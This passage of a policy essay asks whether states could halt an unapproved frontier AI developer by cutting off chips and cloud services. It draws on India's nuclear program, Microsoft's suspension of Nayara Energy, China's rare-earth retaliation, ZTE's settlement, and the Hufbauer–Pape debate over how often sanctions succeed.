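After three decades, the United States, as the supplier, had changed its policy more than India had. India never signed the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, but in 2005 President George W. Bush said the United States would work toward full civil nuclear cooperation with India.

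However, supplier controls did slow India's nuclear weapons program until 1986, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*. In the early 1980s, India left a finished reactor in Madras idle for two years because importing the heavy water to run it would have meant limiting the reactor to peaceful use. China's government later made a similar choice when it kept most Nvidia H200 chips out of the country despite a shortage.

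License keys would be harder to replace than the enriched uranium France supplied to India, because France could not forge an American signature. But if several governments issued the keys, the developer's allies among them could keep signing, much as France and Russia supplied India.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by the Russian state company Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not access its own data even though it had paid for its software licenses, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara moved its internal email to the Indian company Rediff, which could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held.

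Microsoft restored the services on July 30, just before a court hearing, and Nayara then withdrew its case, Outlook Business reports. Nayara credited the court, saying it had disposed of the petition in the company's favor, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about continuing service, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). It did not say that a court had forced it to act. The lawsuit probably contributed to the restoration, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

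Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara took effect immediately but did not shut the refinery. Nayara reduced its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts. Losing a cloud account would harm an AI developer that trained on rented chips far more than losing email harms a refinery.

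Microsoft, an American company, was applying European sanctions to a customer in India, where it also had a business to protect. A cloud provider with offices and customers in the developer's country would face the same problem, because a court there could order it to restore service or pay damages. The enforcing states could reduce this risk by clearly ordering providers by law to stop service and promising to compensate them. Even then, a provider with staff in the developer's country might hesitate.

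### China's rare-earth controls

A target that supplies something important can retaliate against the countries cutting it off. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China responded with broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic devices. According to Tan, China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. The two governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce.

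American tariffs had also provoked China, so the subsidiary rule was not the only cause. But the United States gave up the rule, at least for a time. Enforcement against one developer would badly need it, because without it a blacklisted company can keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries.

In ZTE's case, China had to ask for relief as part of wider talks, but by 2025 it could threaten to withhold materials that American factories needed. Tan sees the truce as a tactical pause, since China can restrict these materials again at any time. The enforcing states could prepare by stockpiling magnets and finding other suppliers, but new mines and factories take years to build. Until then, China could aim its restrictions at whichever member of the coalition seemed most likely to give way.

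An American developer would have even more protection, because the United States could withhold the light sources that ASML needs, as well as access to its financial system, software and military help. Most states without a chip industry have less to retaliate with, though India's control of the used fuel at Tarapur shows that a target can have leverage without dominating a world market.

### What broad studies of sanctions find

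The best-known estimate of how often economic sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), whose third edition uses 174 case studies. An earlier edition covered 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes, a rate usually given as 34 percent. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes.

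| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| The target never made the demanded concessions | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The outcome was unclear | 3 |

Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4 percent. The two results differ mainly because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, while Pape asked whether they worked without force. Hufbauer and colleagues score the policy result and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4 each, then multiply the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, so a case qualifies if sanctions contributed substantially to a partly favorable result, even if military force also contributed. Pape credits sanctions only if the target conceded and nothing else, such as military force, explains the concession better.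 Pape also excludes trade disputes, in which governments bargain over commerce rather than political behavior.

Hufbauer acknowledged in a Cato Unbound debate that success is "in the eye of the beholder". Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the study, disputed Pape's recoding, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) put the academic consensus at a success rate of about 40 percent, but by the less demanding standard of some meaningful change in behavior.

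A government might close its AI developer after the enforcing states both cut off the developer's chips and threatened to sabotage its data centers. Hufbauer and colleagues could count that as a success for the cutoff, but Pape would probably credit the threat of force. The enforcing states might not care which tool had worked, but an enforcement regime that had ruled out force should give more weight to Pape's lower success rate for sanctions.

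Neither rate measures how much a cutoff delays a program. The restrictions on India's nuclear program slowed its work on weapons, even though they failed by Pape's standard. Success rates are therefore relevant if the enforcing states want a government to give in, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many months a chip embargo would add to a training run.

The averages combine very different cases, so they are only a rough guide even to whether governments give in. Most sanctions restrict goods or money that a target can get elsewhere, but only a few companies can make leading AI chips, so a compute cutoff should have better odds of working. However, a government that regards AI as vital to its security has more reason to hold out than one arguing over a minor policy.

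The studies also tend to miss threats that worked, because a government that gives in early is never sanctioned. This makes sanctions as a whole look less effective than they are. That is no reason to expect more from a cutoff in the hypothetical case, though, because the developer's government has already refused to give in to the threat.

### Conditions under which cutoffs worked

Of the five targets, only ZTE did what outsiders demanded. It used American parts every day and had no stockpile large enough to keep its factories running. Huawei and Russian importers had warning and stockpiled supplies. AI chips last for years, so a developer with its own data centers is better placed to withstand a cutoff than any of the five, unless its chips are rented or need license keys.

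ZTE also had no supplier that could replace its American ones within a few weeks. Tarapur could turn to France and then Russia, and Russian arms makers could buy from sellers in China and Hong Kong. A coalition can leave out a country that produces nothing useful, but one outside supplier with enough to spare can undo much of a cutoff. The later figures from Russia suggest that governments can still raise prices and reduce quantities if they keep closing gaps in the controls.

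Clear terms for ending a cutoff also mattered. BIS told ZTE in writing how much to pay and by when, and it lifted the order soon after ZTE complied. Huawei had no comparable way to end its restrictions. According to CSIS, American aims grew from punishing Huawei's dealings with Iran to limiting its network equipment and then its chip design and manufacturing. A company facing more and more objections has little reason to think that giving way on one will end the cutoff, so it might as well spend the money on substitutes.

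Finally, the target's government has to prefer a settlement to a long dispute. ZTE's settlement suited both sides because Beijing saved a large employer and Washington kept control over ZTE's behavior. An international regime could offer a developer a similar settlement, such as a new license after several years under resident inspectors. The cutoff could resume if the developer broke the rules again. The developer's government would find this easier to accept than permanent closure, but the regime would have to let a company that had already trained one unapproved model go back to building frontier AI.
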